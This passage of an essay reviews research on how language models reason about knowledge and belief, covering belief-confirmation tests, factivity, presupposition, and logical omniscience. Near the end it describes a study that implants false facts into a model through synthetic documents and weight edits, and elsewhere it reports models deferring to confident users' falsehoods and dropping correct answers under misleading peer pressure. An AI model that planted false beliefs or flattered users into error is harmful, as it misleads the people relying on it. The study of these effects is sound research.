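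"Yes" was the right answer to every question in the experiment, so an instruction that merely made the models more agreeable would also have raised their scores. Reordering the options rules out a preference for the letter (A) but not for the word "Yes". Questions such as "I believe that p. Do I not believe that p?" would show whether the models were merely agreeing, but Nguyen and Salim leave those to future work.

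Results also varied widely between models. With "believe" and no added instruction, Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of false beliefs and Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 93%, close to their scores on true ones. Three of the four Qwen 3.5 models confirmed only 28 to 35% of false beliefs. The largest of those three, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, is nevertheless good at telling true claims from false ones. In a separate run, it got 89.6% right on "I believe that p. Is it true that p?" and 64.7% on "Do I believe that p?". When it was told not to check the claims, it confirmed 96% of false beliefs.

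The Qwen 3.5 models also stand out in *Pushback in a Haystack*, where their readiness to object depended less than other models' on whether the user had asked for verification. A habit of challenging errors unprompted may lower their scores here, though it helps people looking for information. But Qwen 3.5 27B confirmed 85% of false beliefs, so the habit can't be the same throughout the family.

### Turning down the model's attention to the claim

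Nguyen and Salim then examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next word a language model produces. They measured the share of attention that went to the claim p just before the model began its answer. When p was false, this share was higher in all ten models on the questions they went on to get wrong. The difference was statistically significant in nine of them, even after the researchers allowed for longer claims attracting more attention.

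A model might attend more to p because it is checking p, or for some unrelated reason. To test for a causal effect, Nguyen and Salim reduced the attention from the answer to the claim while the model was generating. The model computes a score for each earlier word, takes the exponential of each score, and divides by the total to get each word's share of attention. They added a negative number α to the score of each word in the claim, which multiplies its exponential by e^α. With α = −2, the exponential falls to about 14% of its former value before the division.

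In Llama 3.1 8B, setting α = −2 raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%. As a control, Nguyen and Salim applied the same change to "I believe that p. Is it true that p?", where "Yes" is wrong if p is false. Accuracy on false claims fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model had not simply become more inclined to say "Yes".

The change worked in no other model. Qwen 3.5 9B gained one point, within the margin of error, seven others moved by a point or less, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B were already above 97% and had little room to improve, but three of the Qwen models started at 58 to 65% and hardly moved. The claim may still influence the answer in those models, because the change weakened only the direct route from one to the other. The words of the prompt could still attend to one another, so information about p could reach the answer through the other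 words of the question.

### A missing concept, the wrong question, or a fair answer

The most pessimistic explanation is that models have no concept of a belief that differs from reality. Zou offered a milder version of this, telling Dolan that the results suggest models "do not have a good mental model of the users".

The third-person results already make it unlikely that the newer models lack the concept, but a model biased towards answering "Yes" would also do well on those questions. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used a test that such a model could not pass. Their prompts had the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", with the two sentences in random order. The model had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". A model that always repeated the last colour mentioned,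 or always gave the real one, would fail on half the items.

Capable models passed the simpler version. In a harder version, the model had to work out what someone believed. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, then Ben paints it red. Carol sees only Anna do it, so she thinks the cup is blue. Three models with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) failed because they gave the most recent colour or answered unreliably, while three with about 7 billion solved it. GPT-4o made no mistakes, although in KaBLE it confirmed only 64.4% of users' false beliefs.

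Steele and colleagues also located the distinction between belief and reality inside the network. They found a small part of a model's internal activity that holds the colour. When they copied it from a prompt about a red cup into a prompt about a blue one, the answer changed from blue to red. This part controlled answers about belief and answers about reality almost equally, so it holds the colour without marking it as believed or real. A different part, active where the model reads the question, selects which of the two colours to report. Changing only that part switched the answer from the belief to the reality and back.

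If something similar happens in KaBLE, the user's belief is available in the network and the error arises when the model interprets the question. That would fit the task-confusion explanation very well. However, these prompts concern a third person and an arbitrary colour, about which the model learned nothing in training. No one has tested whether the same mechanism works when a user is wrong about antibiotics. A missing concept also remains a real possibility for the smallest models, since Llama 3.2 3B confirmed only 41% of users' *true* beliefs.

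Young children make a similar mistake. Under the age of four, they often reject "John thinks that giraffes have stripes" because giraffes have no stripes (*Lewis, Hacquard & Lidz in LL&D*, 2017). Shevaun Lewis, Valentine Hacquard and Jeffrey Lidz of the University of Maryland argue that the children understand the sentence but misjudge why the speaker is saying it, whereas earlier accounts had blamed an immature grasp of other minds or of grammar. Adults often use belief reports to talk about the world, as in "I think the stove is still hot", which is meant to tell the listener about the stove rather than the speaker's state of mind. When the researchers made beliefs the obvious topic, the children did better, much as the models did when told that their job was not fact-checking.

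The stove example also suggests why models have more trouble with the user's beliefs than with James's. "I think the stove is hot" is usually a cautious way of asserting that it is, whereas "James thinks the stove is hot" is more likely to be about James. Training offers another explanation, because it teaches models to correct their users but gives them no reason to correct James. Dolan reports that the KaBLE researchers lean towards training as the cause, but their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. A story in which James tells Mary "I believe that p" could, because it keeps the first-person wording but the speaker is not the user. If models then confirmed that James holds the false belief, that would rule out the wording as the cause.

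Some philosophers would defend models that respond to a user's question "Do I believe that p?" by looking into p. Gareth Evans observed that someone asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" has to consider the same things as if the question were "Will there be a third world war?" On this view, known as transparency, people find out what they believe about p by thinking about p, so these models would be doing what the user would do.

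This defence is weak. Evans's speaker learns what he himself believes by thinking about p, but a model that does the same learns at most what the model believes, and the question was about the user. Even the believer can answer such a question in another way. *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* describes someone who remembers sincerely telling a friend that morning that a world war was coming. She can infer that she believes it without considering the evidence again. In belief confirmation, the model can make this kind of inference even more easily, because the user's sincere statement is in the prompt.

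A user who asks "Do I believe that p?" may well want to know whether p is true, and "No" would then be a clumsy attempt to help. But "James believes that p. Does James believe that p?" is just as odd, and newer models answer it correctly 95% of the time, so the oddity alone may not explain the errors. Zou's question about what fraction of the brain the user believes we use is not odd, yet by his account ChatGPT avoided answering it too. Even when the question is strange, "No" is a bad reply. On one view of self-knowledge described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, anyone who answers "I believe that it's raining" with "no, you don't" has misunderstood the social rules that give people authority over their own minds.

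Overall, the evidence favours a version of task confusion. Models above a modest size can keep a belief apart from the facts, but checking the facts interferes with answering about the belief, especially when the believer is the user. "Confusion" may understate the problem, given how badly the models did when the prompt told them both to check the facts and to answer about the belief.

Nobody seems to have published belief-confirmation results for the current frontier models. The newest models that Suzgun and colleagues name date from early 2025, and Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models. The nearest evidence comes from *FANToM*, a test in which people join and leave a conversation and the model has to track what each of them believes and knows. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports results for several 2026 models on a fifth of the test's material. A model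 gets credit for a scenario only if it correctly answers every question about the participants' beliefs and knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, compared with 87.5% for graduate students and 12.3% for the best model of 2023. In one failure, Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if a man who arrived late knew a story told before he came in. The model attributed its own information to him, though here nobody had stated a false belief and there was no user to correct.

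## Knowledge that must be true

Factivity (Kp → p) is an entailment. If "Mary knows that the pharmacy is open" is true at a world, so is "The pharmacy is open". *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) uses a general definition, on which any operator O is factive if Op implies p. "It is true that" meets this condition, but "it is possible that" doesn't. Linguists classify verbs in much the same way, counting "know", "realise" and "be aware" as factive and "believe", "hope" and "claim" as non-factive.

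Factive verbs also presuppose that p is true, often even in sentences that don't entail p. A test that uses such sentences doesn't measure whether a model respects the axiom that knowledge entails truth.

### Entailment and presupposition

A sentence's presupposition is what its speaker takes for granted. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2023) gives the example "Jane returned to New York", which presupposes that Jane has been there before. The speaker treats the earlier visit as shared knowledge instead of asserting it. Listeners who hadn't heard of the visit normally accept that it happened, which linguists call accommodation.

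In the logic, "James doesn't know that the shop is shut" doesn't imply that the shop is shut, although we would conclude that it is if a friend said this. ¬Kp is true if p is false, or if p is true but James can't rule out that it is false. Mary's two-world model includes both cases. The pharmacy is shut at w1 and open at w2, and in both worlds Mary doesn't know that it is open.

| Sentence | Does it entail that the shop is shut? | Does it normally convey that the shop is shut? |
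|---|---|---|
| James knows that the shop is shut | Yes | Yes |
| James doesn't know that the shop is shut | No | Yes |
| Does James know that the shop is shut? | No | Yes |
| If James knows that the shop is shut, he'll go elsewhere | No | Yes |
| James doesn't believe that the shop is shut | No | No |
| James doesn't know whether the shop is shut | No | No |

Linguists say a presupposition "projects" when it survives in negations, questions and conditionals like these. Speakers can still cancel it. "James doesn't know that the shop is shut, because it isn't" is slightly awkward but makes sense as a correction of someone who said he knew. "James knows that the shop is shut, but it isn't" is a contradiction.

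If a test says that James doesn't know that the shop is shut, then asks whether it is shut, a logician would answer "undeterminable" but an ordinary listener would answer "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would have learned how people use "know", but its score wouldn't show whether it follows the rule that whatever is known is true (Kp → p). KaBLE avoids this problem because all its premises about knowledge are affirmative, and the logician and the listener would give the same answer for affirmative sentences.

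Replacing "that" with "whether" removes the presupposition, as the last row shows, but it also makes the claim stronger than ¬Kp. "James doesn't know whether the shop is shut" means ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p, which also excludes the case where James knows that the shop is open. A tester who wants plain ¬Kp has to write something stilted like "It is not the case that James knows that the shop is shut", and even then many readers would probably assume that the shop is shut.

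### What happens when the user says "I know"

In the KaBLE preprint, Suzgun and colleagues found that models confirmed true claims more often when the user said they knew them. Average accuracy was 92.1% after "I know that p", compared with 85.7% when the question had no preface. Models would show this result if they treated knowledge as factive, because the preface would then imply p and even a model that had never come across p could answer correctly. They would also show it if they tended to defer to users who sound sure.

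False claims could help to separate these explanations, but they have no scored answer after "I know". Suzgun and colleagues do report in a footnote how GPT-4o responded to them:

| False claims | "No" | "Undeterminable" | Remainder ("Yes") |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "I know that" | 72.4% | 6.0% | 21.6% |
| Without it | 83.6% | 7.8% | 8.6% |

GPT-4o agreed with a falsehood two and a half times as often when the user claimed to know it. This could harm people who say they know a medical myth is true, because the model is more likely to agree with them.

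Suzgun and colleagues conclude that language models lack a robust understanding of factivity, the principle that knowledge requires truth, but these figures can't establish that. As with the myth about using 10% of our brains, a model can respect factivity whether it answers "No" or "Yes". Even "Undeterminable" makes sense for a model that is unsure about p and doesn't take the user's word for it. To show that GPT-4o violates factivity, a tester would also have to ask it whether the user knows p, and KaBLE has no such question.

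The errors on true claims are no more decisive. In the 7.9% of cases where a model failed to confirm a true statement that the user claimed to know, it may have rejected the statement because it had its facts wrong, which would be a mistake about medicine or history rather than about what knowledge is.

A better test would compare "I know that p" with "I am certain that p", which sounds just as confident but doesn't entail p. If both prefaces raised agreement equally, confidence would be the likely cause. Nguyen and Salim included "am certain" among their 18 expressions, but they left out "know" and asked whether the user held the belief, not whether it was true. They cite Zhou and colleagues (2023), who found that expressions of high certainty *lowered* models' accuracy at answering questions. So confidence alone may not explain the rise from 85.7% to 92.1% on KaBLE.

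### Swapping the verb

Basmov and colleagues ran this kind of comparison with many verbs. They used natural language inference, a type of test in which a model reads two texts and decides whether the first makes the second true, false or neither. They began with pairs such as "A balloon hit a light post" and "Something hit a light post", where the second follows from the first. Then they put the first sentence inside a longer one. "She realized that a balloon hit a light post" still implies that something hit a light post, but "I suspect a balloon hit a light post" does not.

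They used 100 pairs of this kind, 23 types of presupposition trigger (21 of them factives, such as "know" and "be glad") and 23 non-factives. That gave 2,300 items for each group, though GPT-4 answered only a sample of 100 from each. Three people also labelled a sample, with the majority deciding. The table gives the percentage of items on which each judged that the second text was true:

| | Plain sentence | Under presupposition triggers | Under non-factives |
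|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.0 | 65.4 | 51.0 |
| ChatGPT | 53.0 | 72.3 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 100 | 97.0 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31.0 | 32.0 | 29.7 |

GPT-4 scored perfectly under presupposition triggers, but it drew the same conclusion from "I hope that p" almost as readily as from "We are happy that p" (last column). Its correct answers are therefore no evidence that it understood factive verbs.

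GPT-4 did somewhat better on a different set of sentences, which tested the inference from planting blue and purple pansies to planting pansies. It accepted the conclusion 71% of the time under presupposition triggers and 44% under non-factives, while people accepted it 97% and 1% of the time. ChatGPT got the difference backwards, accepting the conclusion 55.7% of the time under presupposition triggers and 60.2% under non-factives. When Basmov and colleagues asked ChatGPT to reason step by step, its answers became more cautious for both kinds of verb. This improved them for non-factives but generally worsened them where the conclusion did follow.

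The low scores of the weaker models are hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 accepted only 39% of the inferences from plain sentences, so its failures on sentences with "realized" may have had nothing to do with that word. This doesn't explain GPT-4's failures, at least on the balloon type of sentence. All these models date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than today's.

A model might do well on a test like this with little more than a list of verbs. In the dataset of *Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity* (2022), 85.5% of the pairs combine a factive verb with a conclusion that follows, or a non-factive verb with one that is left open. A program that looked up the verb and ignored the rest of the sentence could get all of those right. This is arguably fine for affirmative "know", since factivity is a property of the verb itself. The program would go wrong where the surrounding sentence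 matters, and most later research on presupposition has focused on those cases.

### Presuppositions inside conditionals

Older datasets had already moved beyond simple affirmative sentences. NOPE (2021) collected presuppositions from naturally occurring English, and PROPRES (2023) varied both the trigger and the kind of sentence around it. Two studies from 2026 focus on conditionals, whose presuppositions linguists disagree about.

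The sentence "If James walked past, he knows that the shop is shut" has the form q → Kp, where q is "James walked past" and p is "the shop is shut". Because knowledge is factive, this entails q → p (if James walked past, the shop is shut). Many formal theories predict that the sentence presupposes only this conditional, but most listeners would conclude that the shop is shut. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem. The standard illustration is "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife". The theories predict that this presupposes only that Theo has a wife if he hates sonnets, but people infer that he has a wife.

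*Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) turned the problem into an inference test with about 8,500 sentence pairs. Each pair had two labels for whether the unconditional presupposition follows. The label based on human judgment was usually yes, while the one based on theory was always no. The researchers tested four small models, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Before extra training, RoBERTa and DeBERTa matched the human label on all 900 original pairs and the theoretical label on none.

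This result is weak evidence for the human reading because the human label was the same for all 900 pairs, so a program that always answered "it follows" would have matched it too. The altered pairs are more informative. "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch *Star Wars* again" presupposes that Nadia has watched *Star Wars*. If the film is changed to *Titanic*, the sentence tells us nothing about *Star Wars*. On pairs with changes like this, the models correctly withheld the conclusion only 24–52% of the time. After further training on similar conditionals, all four scored below 4% on the altered sentences with "again". They seem to have responded to the trigger word without checking what it applied to.

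The other study, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, asked for degrees instead of labels. It used 90 conditionals, in which the "if" clause was relevant, somewhat relevant or irrelevant to the presupposition. Being a scuba diver is relevant to owning a wetsuit, for example, and liking coffee isn't. The researchers asked 120 people and four models to rate from 0 to 7 how likely the presupposition was to be true. Some saw a line of background about the person in the sentence, and others saw the sentence alone. These are the models' results without the background:

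| Model | Mean rating, relevant | Mean rating, irrelevant | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.83 | 6.53 | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.60 | 6.93 | Not significant |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.60 | 5.17 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.37 | 6.03 | 0.25 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a model put the sentences in the same order as people did, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. Background raised the correlation to 0.30 for Llama, 0.38 for Qwen and 0.26 for Gemini, while GPT-5's remained statistically insignificant.

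GPT-5, the strongest model, oddly agreed least with people, but I don't think this counts straightforwardly against it. According to the theory behind the experiment, a listener can take the wetsuit to depend on the diving, whereas nobody would take it to depend on coffee, so the coffee sentence should convey more firmly that there is a wetsuit. GPT-5 and Gemini rated the irrelevant cases higher, as the theory predicts, but people rated them lower, apparently because they relied on how common it is to own such things.

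A separate model, Claude Haiku 4, also checked the four models' written reasoning against a list of criteria from linguistic theory. Its verdicts agreed with those of two linguistics students about 79% of the time. With background, GPT-5 met 63% of the criteria and Qwen met 39%. The researchers suggest that Qwen matches people by picking up surface associations, but they acknowledge that larger models may just be better at writing explanations.

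Neither study included "know" or any other factive verb. Both used possessives, such as "his wife", as triggers, and the first also used "again". The results give some reason to expect that models will have trouble with "know" in conditionals, but that is a guess based on results for other words.

### What "thinks" suggests

Although "thinks" leaves the truth of p open, "John thinks the book is in the box" can make us suspect that it isn't. The linguist Emmanuel Chemla (2008) is among those who have tried to explain this kind of hint, known as an anti-presupposition. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

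1. The speaker could have said "John knows the book is in the box", which takes it for granted that the book is there.
2. A cooperative speaker who could take that for granted would normally have said so.
3. The speaker chose "thinks", so presumably she couldn't take it for granted.
4. If she is likely to know where the book is, the best explanation is that it is somewhere else.

Step 4 needs an extra assumption about the speaker. Without it, we learn only that she isn't committed to the book being in the box. She can also easily cancel the hint by saying "John thinks it's in the box, and he's right".

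*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) looked for such an effect in 41 open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. The researchers used 192 versions of 12 short stories. A character puts an object in one place, say a box, and someone else moves it to another, say a basket, with or without the character seeing. The last sentence stops just before the location and takes one of two forms, "John thinks the book is in the…" or "John looks for the book in the…". The researchers compared the probabilities that the models assigned to "box" and "basket" as the next word. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 613 participants each completed one story.

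Both people and language models chose the original location, where the object no longer was, more often after "thinks" than after "looks for". In a statistical model that controlled for the other features of the stories, the coefficient for people was −1.02, so "thinks" multiplied the odds of choosing the original location by about 2.8. The median coefficient for the language models was −1.08, and the human coefficient was at the 49th percentile of the language models' coefficients. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect.

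The models resembled people much less in how well they tracked what John had seen. Only 14 of the 41 reliably distinguished the stories where he watched the move from those where he didn't. The best model got 74.5% of the stories right, compared with 82.7% for people. Trott and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the link between "thinks" and falsehood from word patterns, while following the story may require keeping track of who saw what.

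Anti-presupposition is only one possible explanation of the "thinks" effect, because the experiment compared "thinks" with "looks for" and not with "knows". In stories, people often look for things where they then find them. This could make the real location a more likely answer after "looks for", even if "thinks" implies nothing about whether the belief is true. Adding "John knows the book is in the…" would help, because "knows" is factive and only the real location can complete the sentence. If the results for "thinks" and "looks for" were similar when compared with those for "knows", there would be little for anti-presupposition to explain.

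A user who writes "I believe that p" instead of "I know that p" hints at being unsure, and a model that has learned this pattern might be less likely to accept p as true. That would fit the KaBLE finding that models verify true claims less accurately after "I believe" than after "I know", though nobody has tested the connection.

### Can anyone "know" something false?

People sometimes use "know" for things that are false, although so far we have treated the word as implying truth. A survivor of an accident might say "I knew I was going to die out there", and we understand him even though he didn't die. The philosopher Allan Hazlett (2010) used examples like this to argue that the ordinary verb "know" isn't factive. Another of his examples is that everyone knew stress caused ulcers until two Australian doctors showed that bacteria did.

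If Hazlett is right, a model that is given "I know that p" and does not infer p may be following ordinary English. Suzgun and colleagues discuss the objection in an appendix but keep to the strict sense of "know", and the models had no way to infer that this sense was intended.

A common reply is that the survivor is telling the story from the point of view he had at the time. People do this with other words too. "He loved his Picasso until the dealer told him it was a fake" doesn't show that "Picasso" can mean a forgery. If we asked the survivor whether he really knew he was going to die, he would probably say no, he was just sure of it.

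We can check the reply by using sentences without a story around them. "James is convinced that he is going to die out there, but he isn't" is fine, but "James knows that he is going to die out there, but he isn't" sounds contradictory, even though Hazlett's view would seem to allow it. (First-person versions don't work as a check, because "I'm convinced that I'm going to die, but I'm not" sounds bad too.) I find this contrast fairly persuasive. A defender of Hazlett could answer that "know" has two senses and that we hear the strict one in the present tense, but the axiom could still describe that strict sense.

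Hazlett's argument is about the English verb "knows". He concluded that the study of knowledge should be separated from the study of the word, not that people can have knowledge of falsehoods. The K of epistemic logic is factive by stipulation, so no survey of English usage could change that. But the examples do cast doubt on translating "I know that p" as Kp, and every test in English depends on that translation.

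A language model has presumably been trained on plenty of examples of both uses of "know", so a good test would include both. The model should accept "Everyone once knew that stress caused ulcers, although it doesn't" and reject "James knows that stress causes ulcers, but it doesn't". Getting both right would show a better command of "know" than KaBLE's yes-or-no questions can detect.

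## Whether knowledge and belief extend to their consequences

By closure, if Mary knows that it is Sunday and that the pharmacy is shut on Sundays, she also knows that it is shut. Few people would object to that. But possible-worlds models also include necessitation, the rule that she knows every valid formula. Together, the two rules imply that she knows far more than she could ever work out.

### Logical omniscience

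Suppose that q follows logically from p.

1. The formula p → q is valid, because that is what "follows logically" means.
2. By necessitation, Mary knows that p → q.
3. By closure, if Mary knows p, she knows q.

Since q could be any consequence of p, Mary knows everything that follows from p. If q follows only from p and r together, and she knows both, then p → (r → q) is valid and applying closure twice shows that she knows q. Logicians call this result logical omniscience. The same steps work for belief, with B in place of K. Hintikka (1989), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, calls the assumption "obviously mistaken" and admits that it looks like a grave objection to the possible-worlds approach he had introduced.

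The main problem is that some consequences are too hard to find, not that there are too many of them. In a sense we all know infinitely many things, such as that each whole number is smaller than the next, because we could answer correctly for any number. But as *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* points out, omniscient agents know every tautology, however long it is and however little time and memory they have. The textbook way to check whether a formula is a tautology is to write out its truth table, which has 2ⁿ rows for n simple statements, or more than 10³⁰ rows for 100 of them. Faster methods exist for many formulas, but no known method is fast for all of them. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that if we add "all" and "some" to the language, no computer program can correctly decide in every case whether a formula is valid.

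Giving up necessitation helps less than it seems to, because we can apply closure repeatedly. Closure by itself covers only the implications that Mary knows. But if she knows p₁ and each implication in a chain (p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on up to p₁₀₀₀), it follows by closure that she knows p₁₀₀₀, even if she has never put the implications together.

Some philosophers reject closure even for perfect reasoners. In an example from Fred Dretske, a zoo visitor sees a zebra and knows it is one. He also knows that if it is a zebra, it isn't a mule painted with stripes. But he has done nothing to rule out a painted mule, so Dretske denied that he knows it isn't one. Defenders of closure answer that he does know it isn't a painted mule, or else that he never knew it was a zebra. This dispute is about how good his evidence is, whereas the problem of logical omniscience is about how well a person reasons.

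### Two repairs

Awareness logics keep the possible worlds and add, for each agent at each world, a list of the formulas the agent is aware of. Knowledge as defined so far is now called implicit knowledge. An agent explicitly knows p if she knows it implicitly and p is on her list. If Mary's list contains "It is Sunday" and "If it is Sunday, the pharmacy is shut", but not "The pharmacy is shut", she can explicitly know the two premises without explicitly knowing the conclusion. However, the definition places no logical conditions on the list, so it could contain "p and q" but not "q and p". Mary could then explicitly know the first without explicitly knowing the second.

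The other repair adds impossible worlds, where logic breaks down. At one of them it is Sunday, the pharmacy shuts on Sundays, and the pharmacy is open. If one of Mary's K-arrows leads there, she can know both premises without knowing the conclusion. The logic stays the same because only possible worlds determine what is valid. The chapter *Epistemic Logics* considers this more successful than approaches without impossible worlds, but sees a deep problem in deciding which ones to allow. If we allow all of them, Mary may miss even the simplest conclusion, but if we require them to obey some weaker logic, she becomes omniscient about that logic.

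Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compared four approaches, including these two, and found that they can describe the same states of knowledge in some settings but not in others, especially when probability is involved. Whichever approach we choose, we need agents who miss some consequences but still have a moderate command of logic. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, says many proposals fail to combine the two. Rasmussen proposes a dynamic logic that separates what an agent knows from the reasoning she does. On a view like this, we can't say whether Mary knows q until we know how much thinking she has done.

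### A thousand near-certainties

Beliefs can fall short of closure even when time and memory are unlimited. Suppose that believing a statement means giving it a probability of at least 0.999. An editor has checked 1,000 independent statements in a reference book and gives each a probability of exactly 0.999, so she believes every one of them. The probability that they are all true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. She therefore doesn't believe their conjunction and thinks it more likely than not that the book contains a mistake, which seems sensible.

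The loss comes from combining premises. Suppose the editor believes p, and q follows from p alone. Then q is true whenever p is, so it is at least as probable as p and she will believe q too. But the conjunction of just two of her statements has a probability of about 0.998, which is below the threshold.

We can also calculate how much loss is excusable. Call 1 minus a statement's probability its uncertainty. The chance that at least one premise is false can't be more than the sum of their uncertainties, whether or not they are independent. So if q follows from several premises,

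P(q) ≥ 1 − (the sum of the premises' uncertainties).

If p and p → q each have a probability of 0.999, q must have a probability of at least 0.998. An agent who gives q 0.998 falls just short of the threshold for belief but has made no mistake, whereas giving it 0.6 would be a mistake. A tester who records only yes or no can't distinguish these two cases.

The editor's beliefs can be jointly inconsistent. In a book with 6,905 such statements, the probability of at least one mistake is over 0.999, so she believes every statement in the book and also believes that one of them is false. She still obeys the consistency rule (D), because p and not-p can't both have a probability of 0.999. But KD45 rules her out because it requires her to believe the conjunction of everything she believes. Anyone who keeps that requirement must deny that belief is just high probability.

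### What we assume other people have worked out

When we reason about other people, we can go wrong by assuming that they have drawn every conclusion available to them, or by assuming that they have information they lack. Bio and Khemlani (2026), in *Naïve epistemics*, found that people often make the second mistake. They gave participants problems about a scavenger hunt, such as this one:

- Taylor is in the study, and the library is locked.
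- Taylor knows that the password is "pear" if the library contains a globe.
- The library does contain a globe.

It follows that the password is "pear". Many participants concluded instead that Taylor *knows* the password is "pear", which Bio and Khemlani call an omniscience error. They ran several versions, each with between 43 and 55 participants after exclusions:

| Version | Omniscience errors |
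|---|---|
| Original | 44% |
| Different verbs in the problem and in the answer options | 50% |
| "You discover that" added before the last premise | 39% |
| Problem says that the character does not know the fact | 27% |
| Same, but asks what "you" or the character can conclude | 17% |
| Original problems, with typed answers | 13% |

Despite its name, the error has little to do with logical omniscience. Closure applies only if Taylor knows both premises, and she knows only one. Even a perfect reasoner who couldn't get into the library wouldn't know the password. According to Bio and Khemlani, people make the error because they build a mental picture of what Taylor knows and then add the globe to it instead of starting a separate one.

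The 44% error rate probably overstates how often people make this mistake. In half of the original problems the character was in the same room as the object, so it was reasonable to assume that she had seen it. Errors fell to 33% when she was somewhere else. Participants also built their answers by clicking on phrases, and the phrases that mentioned knowledge and belief may have encouraged them to talk about Taylor's mind. But the error rate was still 27% when the problem stated outright that the character didn't know the fact, which is hard to explain in either of these ways.

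People also reject some conclusions that closure requires. If Olga knows that there is a queen in the deck, then by closure and necessitation she knows that there is a queen or a king. Bio and Khemlani list this as a conclusion people find unacceptable, because the problem never mentioned a king.

Nobody seems to have given these problems to language models. The closest evidence comes from *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which sorts the errors that reasoning models make in theory-of-mind tasks. In one type, the model infers from an object's location that a character must think it is there. In another, the model updates a character's belief after an event the character didn't see. Claude Opus 4.8 made the same general kind of mistake about the man who arrived late to a conversation.

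These errors are about who has which information. To find out whether a model treats people as drawing every conclusion from what they know, a test would have to give the character all the premises and vary how hard the conclusion is to reach. Suppose James knows that his locker number is 8,633. Does he know that it is odd? Does he know that it is 89 × 97? Both facts follow from the number by arithmetic, but most people would need a while to find the factors. A model that answers "yes" to both is treating James as if he knew everything that follows from what he knows. "Undeterminable" would be a better answer about the factors, since he may or may not have worked them out. KaBLE has no questions of this kind.

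### Whether a model's own answers carry over

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *EpiK-Eval*, tested whether models could combine facts they had learned from separate documents. They wrote 1,800 short stories, such as one in which Tom goes fishing on Monday, hiking on Wednesday and fishing again on Saturday. They trained one copy of each model on whole stories and another on the same stories split into single-sentence documents. Then they asked questions such as how many times Tom went fishing. The model had to recite the story before answering, and they marked the whole response wrong if there was any error in the recital, the reasoning or the answer.

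The copies trained on separate sentences did much worse, but only because they recited the stories less accurately. When they recited a story correctly, they reasoned about it as well as the other copies did. So these models could draw the conclusion but often failed to recall the premises together. The largest had only about 3 billion parameters, and all came out in 2022 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The distinction between recall and reasoning still matters, because a failure of either can produce the same wrong answer about q.

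Later researchers have tested models on related facts as well as the fact itself. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) paired each of 2,000 questions with about eight "neighbours", which were questions about prerequisites, implications and related themes. Their consistency score is the proportion of the time the model answers the main question correctly, multiplied by the geometric mean of the corresponding proportions for the neighbours. A model that always gets the main question and seven neighbours right scores about 0.92 if it gets an eighth right half the time, and 0 if it never does.

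Xu and colleagues then tried to talk the models out of their answers. Qwen3-30B had answered 995 questions correctly in 30 attempts out of 30, but its accuracy on them fell to 33.8% when the prompt contained misleading material, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. The neighbours helped to predict which answers would survive. In a milder test of peer pressure, accuracy fell by 17.6% on the third or so of questions with the highest consistency scores and by 28.8% on a group of the same size with the lowest. Three other models showed gaps of roughly ten points. (When a model *should* change its answer is a question about belief revision.)

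This is useful for predicting errors, but it only partly tests closure. Many of the neighbouring facts don't follow from the main fact. Those that do are also true, so the model could have learned them separately rather than deriving them. A high score may just mean that the training data covered the topic well.

False facts get around this difficulty, since ordinary training data shouldn't contain their consequences. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 of them in Llama 3.3 70B, including the claim that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F (the right figure is about 350 °F). They used three methods:

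- telling the model the false fact in its instructions
- editing the parts of the network that store the true one
- training the model further on about 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the false fact for granted

The researchers then asked about consequences of the fact without mentioning the fact itself, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs or its likely budget for maintaining ovens. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Giving a model instructions and training it on invented documents both affected answers several steps away from the original claim. For example, one model trained on documents about a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Editing the network sometimes changed the answer to a particular question but did not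 affect these more distant answers.

Part of this success may come from the training documents. Slocum and colleagues generated them from a detailed description of a world where the fact is true, and that description included some of the fact's implications. The model may therefore have read some consequences instead of working them out. The bakery questions also concern likely effects, which don't follow logically from a baking temperature.

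Models that had only been told a false fact often abandoned it when challenged, whereas models trained on documents usually defended the implanted fact unless it was absurd. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. This is hard to describe in terms of possible worlds, because the set of worlds that fits the model's answers seems to change with the task.

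### What it takes to have a belief

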